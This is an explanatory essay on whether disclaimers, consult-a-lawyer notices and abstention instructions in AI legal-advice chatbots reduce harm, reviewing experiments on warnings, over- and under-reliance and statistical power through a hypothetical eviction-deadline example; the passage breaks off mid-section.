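# Disclaimers, consult-a-lawyer notices and abstention instructions in AI legal advice tools: do they reduce harm?

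## The three safeguards and how each is supposed to prevent harm

Disclaimers, referral notices and abstention instructions are safeguards that companies and public bodies add to chatbots to limit the harm from wrong legal answers. A disclaimer is a notice, shown with the tool or its answer, that the answer may be wrong or is not legal advice. A referral notice, included in the answer, recommends consulting a lawyer or another qualified adviser. An abstention instruction is text in the model's prompt, normally hidden from the user, that tells the model to abstain, or decline to answer, when it is unsure or its sources are insufficient. Each safeguard takes only a sentence or two and requires no change to the underlying model, which helps explain why they are so common. Whether they prevent harm depends mostly on how users respond to the notices and whether the model follows the instruction.

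Many of the people who ask AI tools for legal advice have nobody else to check with. According to Lou and Shin (2026) in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, about three-quarters of the roughly twenty million American state civil cases each year involve at least one self-represented litigant, meaning a person without a lawyer. Some of these people now take their evictions, debts and medical malpractice claims to chatbots, as Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*.

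### How a chatbot gets the law wrong

A language model is a program that generates text from statistical patterns. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing until its output resembles that writing, then train it further to answer questions helpfully. It doesn't look up statutes unless the developers have added a search step. It produces plausible text, and plausible text about the law is often true. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the model's sources don't support.

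Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to both stages of training. For the earlier stage, they prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misjudges whether statements are valid, less two correction terms that are small in the cases that matter here. The model counts as judging a statement valid when it gives the statement a high enough probability. Misjudgement is unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Filing deadlines are similar, because nothing in the wording of a housing statute makes ten days more natural than five.

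Kalai and colleagues argue that the later stage, which ought to correct this, often makes it worse. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune a model to these tests get a model that guesses. In the paper's opening example, the researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew it, which was in effect an abstention instruction. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

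A model's legal answers can also be wrong because legislatures amend statutes after its training data ends. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) builds test questions about such changes by pairing the old and new versions of a provision. The right answer depends, too, on facts that the asker may not think to mention. Lou and Shin point out that people without legal training leave out material facts or bury them in a long story, and a model may silently fill the gap with an assumption. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches documents and the model answers from them, helps with outdated law if the system fetches the current page. It cannot supply a fact about the case that the user left out.

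The resulting harm can be permanent. Escher and colleagues give the example of immigrants who relied on unlicensed human advisers. Some missed deadlines for legal residency, and the government deported others. The best-documented problem with chatbots is invented case law. Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer's failed appeal against HMRC* reports that Marc Gunnarsson, who represented himself in a British dispute over £12,918 of coronavirus support, cited three tribunal decisions that did not exist. The tax authority spotted them and the judge criticised him. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that American courts have gone further, imposing heavier sanctions as milder responses fail to deter. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that in New York the duties that come with signing a court paper bind every party, lawyer or not, so a self-represented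 litigant who files a chatbot's fabrications can face sanctions too.

It is harder to show that a chatbot caused a lost claim or a missed deadline. HRD's *FWC slams AI-generated application after ChatGPT-drafted dismissal claim* describes an Australian worker who used ChatGPT to prepare a claim almost two and a half years after his job ended. The employment tribunal called the proceedings "hopeless" and dismissed his application for more time. The claim was already very late when he drafted it, so ChatGPT contributed to a wasted case but did not cause the delay. In *Missed 13 month absolute deadline*, a post on a British benefits forum, an anonymous claimant, beccajayne, blamed ChatGPT and Google for a misunderstanding about an appeal limit, but nobody can check what either displayed. Another member replied with an explanation of the limit, on a forum with a standing notice that nothing posted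 there is legal advice.

### One tenant's question, answered three ways

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. On a Monday, a process server hands a tenant in Riverside, California, an eviction summons and complaint. She asks a chatbot how long she has to respond.

She usually has 10 court days to respond, according to California Courts' *What do these papers mean?* The count starts the day after she receives the papers and skips weekends and court holidays, according to Legal Services of Northern California's *I was just served with court eviction papers*. If no holiday falls in that period, her deadline is the Monday two weeks later. If the server had left the papers with someone else and mailed a copy, she would have 10 extra calendar days from the postmark, according to Riverside Superior Court's flowchart for tenants. California Courts' *Ask for a default judgment*, a guide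 for landlords, explains that a tenant can still file a late answer until the landlord asks the court to enter a default. Once the court enters it, she can no longer file an answer to fight the eviction.

Now suppose that the model's output is "You have 30 days to file a response."

With a disclaimer, she sees that sentence and, under it in smaller type, "AI can make mistakes. This is not legal advice." She still sees the wrong number, but she also has a general reason to doubt it.

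A referral notice follows the same sentence with "You should speak to a tenants' lawyer about your case." A lawyer would quickly correct the number, but the error weakens the referral because a tenant who believes she has 30 days has no reason to hurry to find a lawyer.

With an abstention, she gets something like "I can't give you a reliable deadline. It depends on how the papers reached you, and the rule may have changed. Check your summons and the court's self-help website." The tool gives her no wrong deadline to follow, but she still has to find the right one.

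A flat "I cannot give legal advice" differs from abstention because the model refuses based on the topic, even though it may have had the correct answer available. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a tenant's landlord will not repair the heat. The paper criticizes both a flat refusal and an answer that gives a universal 30-day deadline without considering jurisdiction, statute and forum. It favors a response that explains which facts the deadline depends on.

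### From a notice to a different action

Research on warnings is much older than chatbots. In *Preface to the Special Issue*, a 2010 introduction to a set of warning studies, Mayhorn and Wogalter organise the field using the communication-human information processing model. In this model, a source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver. Before changing their behaviour, the receiver has to notice the warning, keep paying attention to it, understand and remember it, fit it with their existing beliefs and feel motivated to act. Processing can stop at any of these stages, and the warning's surroundings, including other text nearby, also matter.

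The label on a bottle of bleach identifies the hazard, but a chatbot disclaimer leaves the user to find it, so more steps have to succeed before the disclaimer prevents harm. Our tenant has to notice the small type, although it looks the same as it did under every earlier answer. She has to understand that "mistakes" could include the number of days, and doubt that number. Then she has to check it successfully. Disability Rights California's *Eviction (Unlawful Detainer) Process Flowchart*, an older handout still online, gives a deadline of 5 court days, while the court's page gives 10. A tenant who finds only the handout on her seventh court day may conclude that she has already lost. Finally, she has to file on time.

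The pass rates for the five steps multiply. In a hypothetical case where 80% of users get through each step, about 33% complete all five (0.8 to the fifth power). Whatever the real rates are, the share of users who correct their action because of the disclaimer cannot exceed the share who pass the hardest step.

In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), who are lukewarm about general warnings, distinguish three behaviours. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which people can attempt without succeeding. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision. People can do any of these without the others. The tenant might doubt the 30 days and still plan around it because it is the only number she has. She might look it up and find another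 page that is wrong, or disregard the answer without checking it. A survey finding that a warning made people more skeptical is therefore not enough to show that it kept anyone from missing a deadline.

A deadline is also among the easiest legal statements to verify, since courts publish it for free. Case citations are harder to verify. *Who Checks the Citations?* notes that unrepresented litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can fabricate cases. Even if they doubt a citation, they may be unable to check it.

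A referral notice avoids much of this by having a professional check the answer. It works if the tenant can reach and pay a lawyer within 10 court days. Many people cannot afford a lawyer, which is often why they asked a chatbot. A referral to a free legal aid office or the court's self-help center is easier for her to follow, though she still has to get there in time.

An abstention instruction instead relies on the model to decide when not to answer. One common form sets a confidence threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to answer only "if you are more than T % confident" of being correct, with T anywhere from 0 to 100. Other instructions tell the model to answer only from given documents and to decline if the answer is not in them. A threshold is useful only to the extent that the model is well calibrated,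 meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. If the model is 95% confident in the 30-day answer, any threshold below 95% allows that answer, even if it is wrong. Confidence in a rule also does not help when the model lacks a fact about the case, such as how the papers arrived.

After the tool abstains, the user still has a deadline to meet. The safeguard works if she then checks the court's website, but if she asks a second chatbot and it answers "30 days" without qualification, she again risks relying on a wrong answer.

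### Too much trust and too little

Over-reliance means following the tool's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) both use essentially these definitions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* adds that the aim is for people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Researchers have to count the two errors separately because a safeguard can reduce one while increasing the other.

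A standing disclaimer appears under every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't show users which answers are wrong. It can lower their trust in all answers, but telling good answers from bad requires something more, such as a check of the answer itself.

Lower trust on its own can do harm. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 out of 100 legal questions right, and a warning leads people to discard a fifth of its answers at random. On average, they discard 2 wrong answers and 18 right ones. The warning then reduces harm only if acting on a wrong answer does, on average, more than nine times as much harm as going without a right one. Perhaps it does when the wrong answer could lead to deportation. The harm also depends on what people do after they discard an answer. If the tenant rejects a correct answer and checks the court's website, she loses ten minutes. But if the chatbot had correctly told her she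 had 10 court days, and the notice put her off so much that she did nothing, she would lose by default, just as she would have by trusting the incorrect figure of 30.

### Why the notices exist

These notices are meant to keep providers within the law as well as to protect users. American states prohibit the unauthorized practice of law, which is giving legal advice or services without a licence. The details vary by state, but Escher and colleagues describe the usual rule as allowing anyone to provide general legal information and only a licensed lawyer to apply the law to a particular person's situation. For example, "Tenants in California usually have 10 court days" is general information, while "you should file this answer by Monday, raising this defence" applies the law to one person's case. The rule is meant to protect the public from incompetent help, and people harmed by a nonlawyer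 generally cannot sue for malpractice. It also shields lawyers from competition, and Escher and colleagues cite research finding that lawyers file more of the complaints than consumers do.

A disclaimer can be enough to keep software from counting as unlicensed legal practice. In January 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for producing wills and similar documents, amounted to practising law, and banned its sale in the state. The legislature responded by exempting software that "clearly and conspicuously" states that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice, and the Fifth Circuit lifted the ban that June in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc* (1999). The exemption applies if the statement is present and conspicuous, whether or not anyone acts on it.

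The Texas House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) records the debate over the bill. Supporters expected the warnings to keep consumers from being fooled into thinking they never needed a lawyer. Some opponents worried about "cyber lawyers", interactive programs that question the user and then give an opinion on the facts, a description that fits chatbots fairly well. Others thought the bill's warning was too weak, because a program could carry it while the rest of the packaging promised to replace an attorney.

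The other motive is to limit liability. OpenAI's terms from October 2025 bar people from using its services for tailored legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) read the clause as an attempt to shift responsibility to the user. One of them said it may also make malpractice claims harder, since such a claim needs some kind of agreement to give legal advice. ChatGPT continued to draft contracts on request. Another of the lawyers, Oliver Roberts, expected the terms to hurt mainly self-represented litigants, who would keep using it for legal advice anyway.

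## Warnings of three strengths shown before a legal chatbot

The most direct test of disclaimers on legal advice is a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025). The student asked more than 900 participants whether they had ever used an AI chatbot for legal advice, then randomly assigned them to five groups. Three groups each saw a warning of a different strength: weak, medium or strong. A fourth saw a marketing claim modelled on OpenAI's statements about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. The control group saw neither. All participants then read a legal scenario, said what they would do, consulted a working chatbot inside the survey and answered questions about its advice.

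The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in the chatbot or deter people from relying on it. The thesis's abstract calls the effects of the stronger warnings "modest, though inconclusive". The bar exam claim made no significant difference to trust either, although qualitative evidence suggested that it may have swayed some individuals.

The abstract does not give the wording of the warnings, the outcome scales or the effect sizes, but it describes the warnings as styled after those on leading chatbots. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) quotes two of those from August 2024. ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Google's Gemini had a slightly longer one that told users to double-check its responses. Neither mentions law or deadlines. The thesis's strong warning may have been much more specific than these or only more emphatic. The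 result is more discouraging if people ignored a specific warning, such as "this chatbot often gets filing deadlines wrong", than if they ignored the usual sentence in bolder type.

In the thesis, 21% of participants had used a chatbot for legal advice before, and the vast majority of them had found the advice credible and acted on it. More recently, JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) found that 233 of 1,428 people in Britain with a legal dispute in the past two years, or 16%, had discussed it with a chatbot. The Princeton figure instead covers everyone in the sample, whether or not they had recently had a dispute. Neither figure shows how many people checked the advice before acting on it, though *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users, finds that most do not.

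### What a null result can show

A non-significant result means that chance alone could easily have produced differences as large as those observed, not that the warnings did nothing. Halsey (2025), writing for biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, notes that the usual p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it.

How much we can learn from a null result depends on the experiment's power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers often express that size as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). If 900 people were split into five equal groups, each group would have 180 members. Comparing one warning group with the control group at the usual 5% significance level would give about an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.30, but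 only about a 30% chance of detecting a d of 0.15.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) planned for an effect that small in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, recruiting 700 people per group to detect a d of 0.15. Aydin and Malle (2024) used about 100 per group in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, but were looking for a d of 0.40 or more.

An effect of 0.15 standard deviations could still be worth having. Suppose that half of users would follow a chatbot's advice without a warning, and that a warning lowers everyone's willingness by that amount. If willingness follows a bell curve, about 44% would follow the advice after seeing the warning, which is six fewer people in every hundred. The warning takes almost no effort to display, but whether the reduction is good depends on how many of those six had received a wrong answer. An experiment the size of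 the Princeton one would fail to detect an effect this small about seven times in ten, so "modest, though inconclusive" is roughly the result to expect if the effect were real.

To show that a warning makes no useful difference, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the smallest effect they would care about, then test whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the method for psychologists. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) used it in a study of 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that argued for public policies. The chatbot moved people's attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest effect they would care about was 3.7 points. The 90%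 confidence interval for the label's effect ran from about −2 to +2, so they could conclude that the label made practically no difference.

The Princeton sample is too small to support a conclusion like that. With 180 people per group, the same kind of interval extends about 0.17 standard deviations to each side of the result. Even if a warning group and the control group had had equal results, the data could not have ruled out a d of 0.15. Pooling the three warning groups would narrow the interval somewhat, but it would mix weak warnings with strong ones. The thesis provides decent evidence against a large effect but little evidence about a small one.

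The control group saw no warning in the survey, but anyone in it who had used ChatGPT had probably seen one there. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of the participants who saw no AI label later remembered seeing one. The Princeton comparison therefore measures the effect of one more warning on people who may have already seen many, and it can't show what would happen if companies removed all the warnings.

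The control group may also have received a referral notice. Schneiders and colleagues print three answers ChatGPT-4o gave to British legal questions, and all three suggest getting legal help. If the Princeton chatbot did the same, every group saw a referral notice, and the experiment measured only the effect of adding a warning to it.

Trust and reliance are also hard to interpret because the abstract does not separate good answers from bad ones. If the chatbot was mostly right, participants who relied on it despite the warning did well. An experimenter needs questions with known answers to tell over-reliance from sensible reliance, which is why Bo and colleagues used law school admission questions in their own test of a disclaimer.

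The Princeton survey used a hypothetical scenario and its participants didn't risk losing a home, so it can't show whether a tenant with a real summons would check the chatbot's answer more or less carefully. She might check more carefully because so much depends on the answer, or less carefully because she is frightened and short of time.

Participants also used the chatbot in a single session, whereas regular users see the same notice for months. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that disclosures weaken as people get used to them. If so, a single session overstates how well a warning works in daily use. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from experience instead, by having them discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot that carried no warning. When participants learned the right answer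 after each conversation, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them only 21% of the time. Without that feedback it persuaded them 48% of the time, and they trusted it no less than one that was always right. People with legal problems mostly lack such feedback, and the tenant with the wrong deadline may get none until the court enters a default against her.

These problems matter more than the fact that this is a student's thesis. Random assignment is the right design for the question, and the sample is about three times the combined sample of Schneiders and colleagues' three experiments. But it is still a single experiment, and repeating it with 700 people per group would be more useful than debating it further.

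### Telling people that the adviser is an AI

The mildest notice only tells users that the adviser is an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. Schneiders and colleagues tested how such a label affects people's responses to legal advice, although their main question was whether lay people prefer advice from a lawyer or a model.

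In the first experiment, 100 people in Britain each read 18 legal questions about traffic, planning and property, modelled on posts to a Reddit forum. ChatGPT-4o had written half of the answers each person saw, and lawyers the other half. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each answer. Half of the participants saw a line above each answer saying whether a lawyer or a large language model had written it. The second experiment repeated the version without this line with 78 new people.

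| Average willingness to act (1 to 9) | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, people were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers', and the repeat found the same difference. When the source was shown, the preference disappeared because the lawyers' rating was higher than in the group that didn't see the label. The model's rating was higher too, but only slightly. Schneiders and colleagues suspect that participants felt they ought to trust a lawyer.

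The groups were small, so this result does not rule out that the label lowers the model's rating. A rough 95% confidence interval for the label's effect, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from a fall of about 0.25 points to a rise of about 0.6. The evidence that the label changed the gap between the two sources is also weak. The change was only just significant (p = 0.04), and under the researchers' second method of analysis, the Bayes factor, the evidence for it was "anecdotal".

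Perhaps the label made no difference because people had already guessed which answers came from a model. The third experiment tested this by asking another 110 people to read the same advice, almost unchanged, and rate each text from "definitely LLM generated" to "definitely lawyer generated". Schneiders and colleagues reported an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.59. This means that a person had about a 59% chance of giving a randomly chosen lawyer's text a more lawyerly rating than a randomly chosen model's text, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1, so people did only slightly better than guessing.

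So the label gave participants information they mostly lacked, but there is no sign that it made them more cautious about the model. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, by contrast, 98 to 99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label had almost nothing to add. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found much the same with written messages about public policy. Only 31% of readers who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. Telling readers that an expert AI model had written it changed their beliefs about the author, but made no significant difference to how much the message persuaded them.

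In legal tools, the label "this answer comes from an AI" probably does little by itself, because people can take it as a recommendation. A notice about mistakes at least tells them the answer may be wrong, which is a reason not to treat the two as interchangeable.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was accurate, so their ratings don't measure over-reliance. Their printed examples suggest that accuracy could matter. In one, a person asks about a council that has refused permission for a metal fence. ChatGPT-4o recommends complying with the council's directives. The lawyer explains that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission unless the property is protected in some way, and that the general rules don't restrict its colour or material. A reader who acts on ChatGPT-4o's answer may give up a fence that the law allows. However, that answer also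 recommends consulting a specialist, so someone willing to "act on" it may only mean that they would see a solicitor.

The writing samples were also narrow. Three lawyers, one of whom co-wrote the paper, supplied all the human advice. The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers' and used more complex language, and some readers may have taken the complexity as a sign of quality.

### Changed opinions and unchanged influence

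Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings that did name a specific fault, sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. They did not test legal advice. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life, such as having excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no warning. The other three saw a banner above the chat throughout. For one group it read "This chatbot is AI, not human", and for another it warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The last group saw that second warning with an extra sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

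The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any outcome. The other two slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but did not significantly change how far people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d compared with no banner, with 95% confidence intervals for the last two outcomes.

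| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms added |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between perception and influence, and that warnings may offer "a false sense of protection". Their results support this less firmly than the paper's title suggests. The longer warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11, which was significant, and lowered people's belief that they were in the right by nearly as much, 0.09, which wasn't. The researchers had also decided beforehand to treat a warning as having no meaningful effect only if the confidence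 interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. For the belief about being in the right, neither warning's interval did. The best evidence for the gap is that the longer warning's effect on willingness to repair was close to zero, with an interval that excluded an improvement above 0.09.

These results don't conflict with the Princeton thesis, which detected no effect on trust. An experiment with 180 people per group would detect a fall in trust of 0.11 less than 20% of the time, and a fall of 0.18 about 40% of the time. Legal warnings could have the same modest effect on opinions, and the thesis would probably have failed to detect it.

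It is uncertain whether the gap carries over to legal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this question about banners saying that a chatbot may make mistakes, but do not answer it. They suggest that flattery works partly by making users feel understood, and none of their banners reduced that feeling. The correct filing deadline does not depend on whether a user feels understood, and the user can look it up. They also suggest that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, and this explanation fits legal disclaimers better. For example, a tenant can believe that chatbots make mistakes and still not suspect that the answer she received is wrong.

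Aydin and Malle found some evidence of the gap with legal material. They had people read about a parole decision or an insanity plea and say which outcome they supported, then gave them an argument from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor". In their first study, with 196 people, the arguments moved opinions by about 5 to 9 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between the two advisers. Yet people approved of the AI less, rating it 49 out of 100 in the insanity case against 59 for the human. Approval of the adviser did not correlate significantly with how far the argument moved people. However, the participants were judging a stranger's case and had no decision of their own to make.

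People can also trust one adviser more than another without acting differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that people judged AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their decisions about donating money did not differ.

Some notices do have an effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. This roughly halved the shift in attitudes, to 6.3 points. Unlike the plain label, this notice gave people new information about the conversation they were about to have. But disclosing a motive doesn't always work. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment on choosing between two funds, in which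 a chatbot steered people just as strongly when they knew it came from a bank with an interest in the choice.

The best counter-evidence comes from a simulated medical task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify images of tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Participants who learned in advance how often the AI was wrong followed fewer of its incorrect suggestions. Stressing its error rate worked better than stressing its accuracy, although "20% wrong" and "80% correct" mean the same thing. A second experiment used a general warning about AI errors and biases, which is closer to a chatbot disclaimer. This warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's bias in later decisions they made alone.

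In the third experiment, one group classified the samples without AI. They made fewer errors than the people who had the AI's help, even those who had seen the warning. The participants could do the task reasonably well themselves, and a warning gave them a reason to trust their own judgment over the AI's. Someone who asks a chatbot how long she has to answer an eviction complaint usually doesn't have her own answer. To help her, the warning has to prompt her to look for another source, which is much harder to achieve with one sentence.

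## A one-sentence disclaimer tested on law school admission questions

The Princeton results leave over-reliance unclear. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) measured it in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* by testing a disclaimer on advice they knew to be right or wrong. They recruited 400 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. One question says that where helmets are optional off the road, cyclists who always wear them have fewer collisions than those who wear them only on the road, yet making helmets compulsory everywhere does not reduce collisions. Participants had to pick which of five statements best explains both facts. The explanation is that only very careful riders wear a helmet when they don't have to. In a separate task, participants estimated how many chickpeas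 or jellybeans were in a jar.

Participants first answered alone, then read advice labelled as ChatGPT's and answered again. The researchers had prepared the advice with GPT-4o. They gave good and bad advice equally often, and both kinds came with an argument. Right answers at either stage earned a bonus, up to 26 cents in total.

A quarter of the participants, the control group, saw only the advice. Another quarter saw advice that always ended with "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", plus a caveat that the chatbot might lack the user's full context. Of the remaining two groups, one saw the advice with GPT-4o's less certain words highlighted in red or pink, and the other saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

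### Following, resisting and the ratio between them

Bo and colleagues counted only the cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, because someone who already agrees with the advice has nothing to decide. They then calculated three measures:

- The rate of following correct advice is the share of people who switched to the chatbot's answer when it was right. A low rate means under-reliance.
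- The rate of resisting wrong advice is the share who did not switch when the chatbot was wrong. A low rate means over-reliance.
- The appropriate reliance ratio is the rate of following correct advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, which is one minus the rate of resisting it.

On the LSAT questions, the control group followed 66% of the correct advice and 56% of the wrong advice, a ratio of 1.17. That is not far above 1, the ratio at which people follow wrong advice as readily as correct advice.

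The ratio should be read alongside the two rates. Someone who follows 10% of correct advice and 5% of wrong advice scores 2, higher than any group in the experiment, but ignores nine out of ten correct answers.

Following advice has to be defined differently for estimates, because people can move part of the way towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 300 chickpeas, reads advice of 500 and settles on 400 has moved halfway. Bo and colleagues calculated the results for three cut-offs: any move towards the advice, a move of more than halfway, and a move of nearly all the way. For this task, advice counts as good if it would have improved the participant's own estimate. The table compares the control group with the disclaimer group.

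| Task and definition of following | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT questions | 0.66 to 0.71 (p = .2) | 0.44 to 0.56 (p = .05) | 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04) |
| Estimates, any move | 0.91 to 0.91 (p = .4) | 0.15 to 0.22 (p = .1) | 1.07 to 1.17 (p = .2) |
| Estimates, more than half of the way | 0.80 to 0.74 (p = .2) | 0.39 to 0.47 (p = .1) | 1.32 to 1.38 (p = .4) |
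| Estimates, nearly all of the way | 0.47 to 0.39 (p = .2) | 0.68 to 0.79 (p = .02) | 1.45 to 1.91 (p = .2) |

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer group resisted more of the wrong advice without following less of the correct advice, and its ratio rose significantly. Neither of the elaborate designs had this result. People who saw them also resisted more wrong advice, at rates of 0.62 and 0.63, but they followed less of the correct advice, although those falls were not significant. The disclaimer was also the only design under which people who switched to the chatbot's answer gained less confidence when that answer was wrong than when it was right. It did not noticeably slow people down.

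The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the estimates. At the strictest cut-off, it made people better at resisting bad advice, but they also seemed to follow good advice less often, as we would expect if it made them warier of all advice.

The LSAT result is also weaker than the p-values suggest. In the researchers' full results table, no p-value is above .5, even where two groups scored the same, which suggests that each test counted chance differences in only one direction. Counting both directions, as most studies do, would roughly double the values, to about .08 for the ratio and .10 for resisting wrong advice. The table also contains twelve comparisons for the disclaimer alone, and with that many, one result around .04 is not very surprising. However, the rate of resisting bad advice rose in all four rows, so I suspect the disclaimer made people somewhat more cautious.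 I am less sure that it made them better at telling good advice from bad.

### What the difference means for a thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people receive wrong advice that contradicts their own first answer. At the LSAT rates, about 560 would follow it without the disclaimer and about 440 with it. The disclaimer would therefore keep about 120 people from switching to a wrong answer, which is a large effect for a sentence so easy to add.

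Not all 120 end up with the right answer, though. Participants' first answers on the LSAT questions were right only 36% of the time, which means many people who resisted the chatbot's wrong answer kept a wrong answer of their own. After the advice, accuracy across all four groups was 46%, and the disclaimer group did not do significantly better than the control group.

The calculation also covers only wrong advice, whereas a useful legal tool is mostly right. Suppose instead that 1,000 people disagree with a tool that is right in 900 of those cases and wrong in 100.

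| Out of 1,000 disagreements | Without the disclaimer | With the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow wrong advice | 56 | 44 |
| Reject correct advice | 306 | 261 |
| Total mistakes about whether to follow the tool | 362 | 305 |

The disclaimer now keeps only 12 people from following wrong advice. The other 45 of the 57 mistakes it appears to prevent come from people following correct advice more often, the part of the result that could most easily be due to chance. Each group saw correct advice that contradicted its first answers only about 65 times, so the five-point rise has a margin of error of at least 15 points in either direction.

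If the disclaimer actually lowered the rate of following correct advice by 1.3 percentage points, 12 more people would reject a right answer, as many as it protected. If the changes were those at the strictest cut-off for the estimates, 11 fewer people would follow bad advice and 72 more would reject good advice. Bo and colleagues did not measure how much harm either mistake does.

### From a logic puzzle to a filing deadline

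Bo and colleagues chose the LSAT partly because it tests reasoning and requires no knowledge of law. They wanted questions that an ordinary person could work out, and excluded factual questions that people either know or don't, which would include questions about filing deadlines.

Participants who read "verify this information" could reread the puzzle and check the chatbot's argument against it, because everything they needed was on the screen. The researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. The experiment therefore shows that the disclaimer can prompt people to recheck an argument. Rereading "You have 30 days to file a response" doesn't help our tenant, because it contains no argument to check. She has to look up the rule. That might be easier than answering an LSAT question, but the experiment doesn't show how many people would do it.

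Every participant also answered the question before seeing the advice. Bo and colleagues point out that answering first makes people think, even without a disclaimer, and that users increasingly skip this step and rely on the model by default. A participant who had already reasoned their way to option C could reject the chatbot's option B and go back to C, whereas the tenant has no earlier answer to return to. The two bonuses may also have distorted the results, because participants could improve their odds of winning at least one by giving a different answer each time.

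A warning may change people's behaviour in a way its designers did not want. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) ran an experiment with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo, who practised algebra using tutoring software with a fox character called Maddox. Some pupils read that Maddox "can make mistakes" and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others read only that they should read his messages carefully. Maddox made no mistakes, because the researchers had written all his hints in advance.

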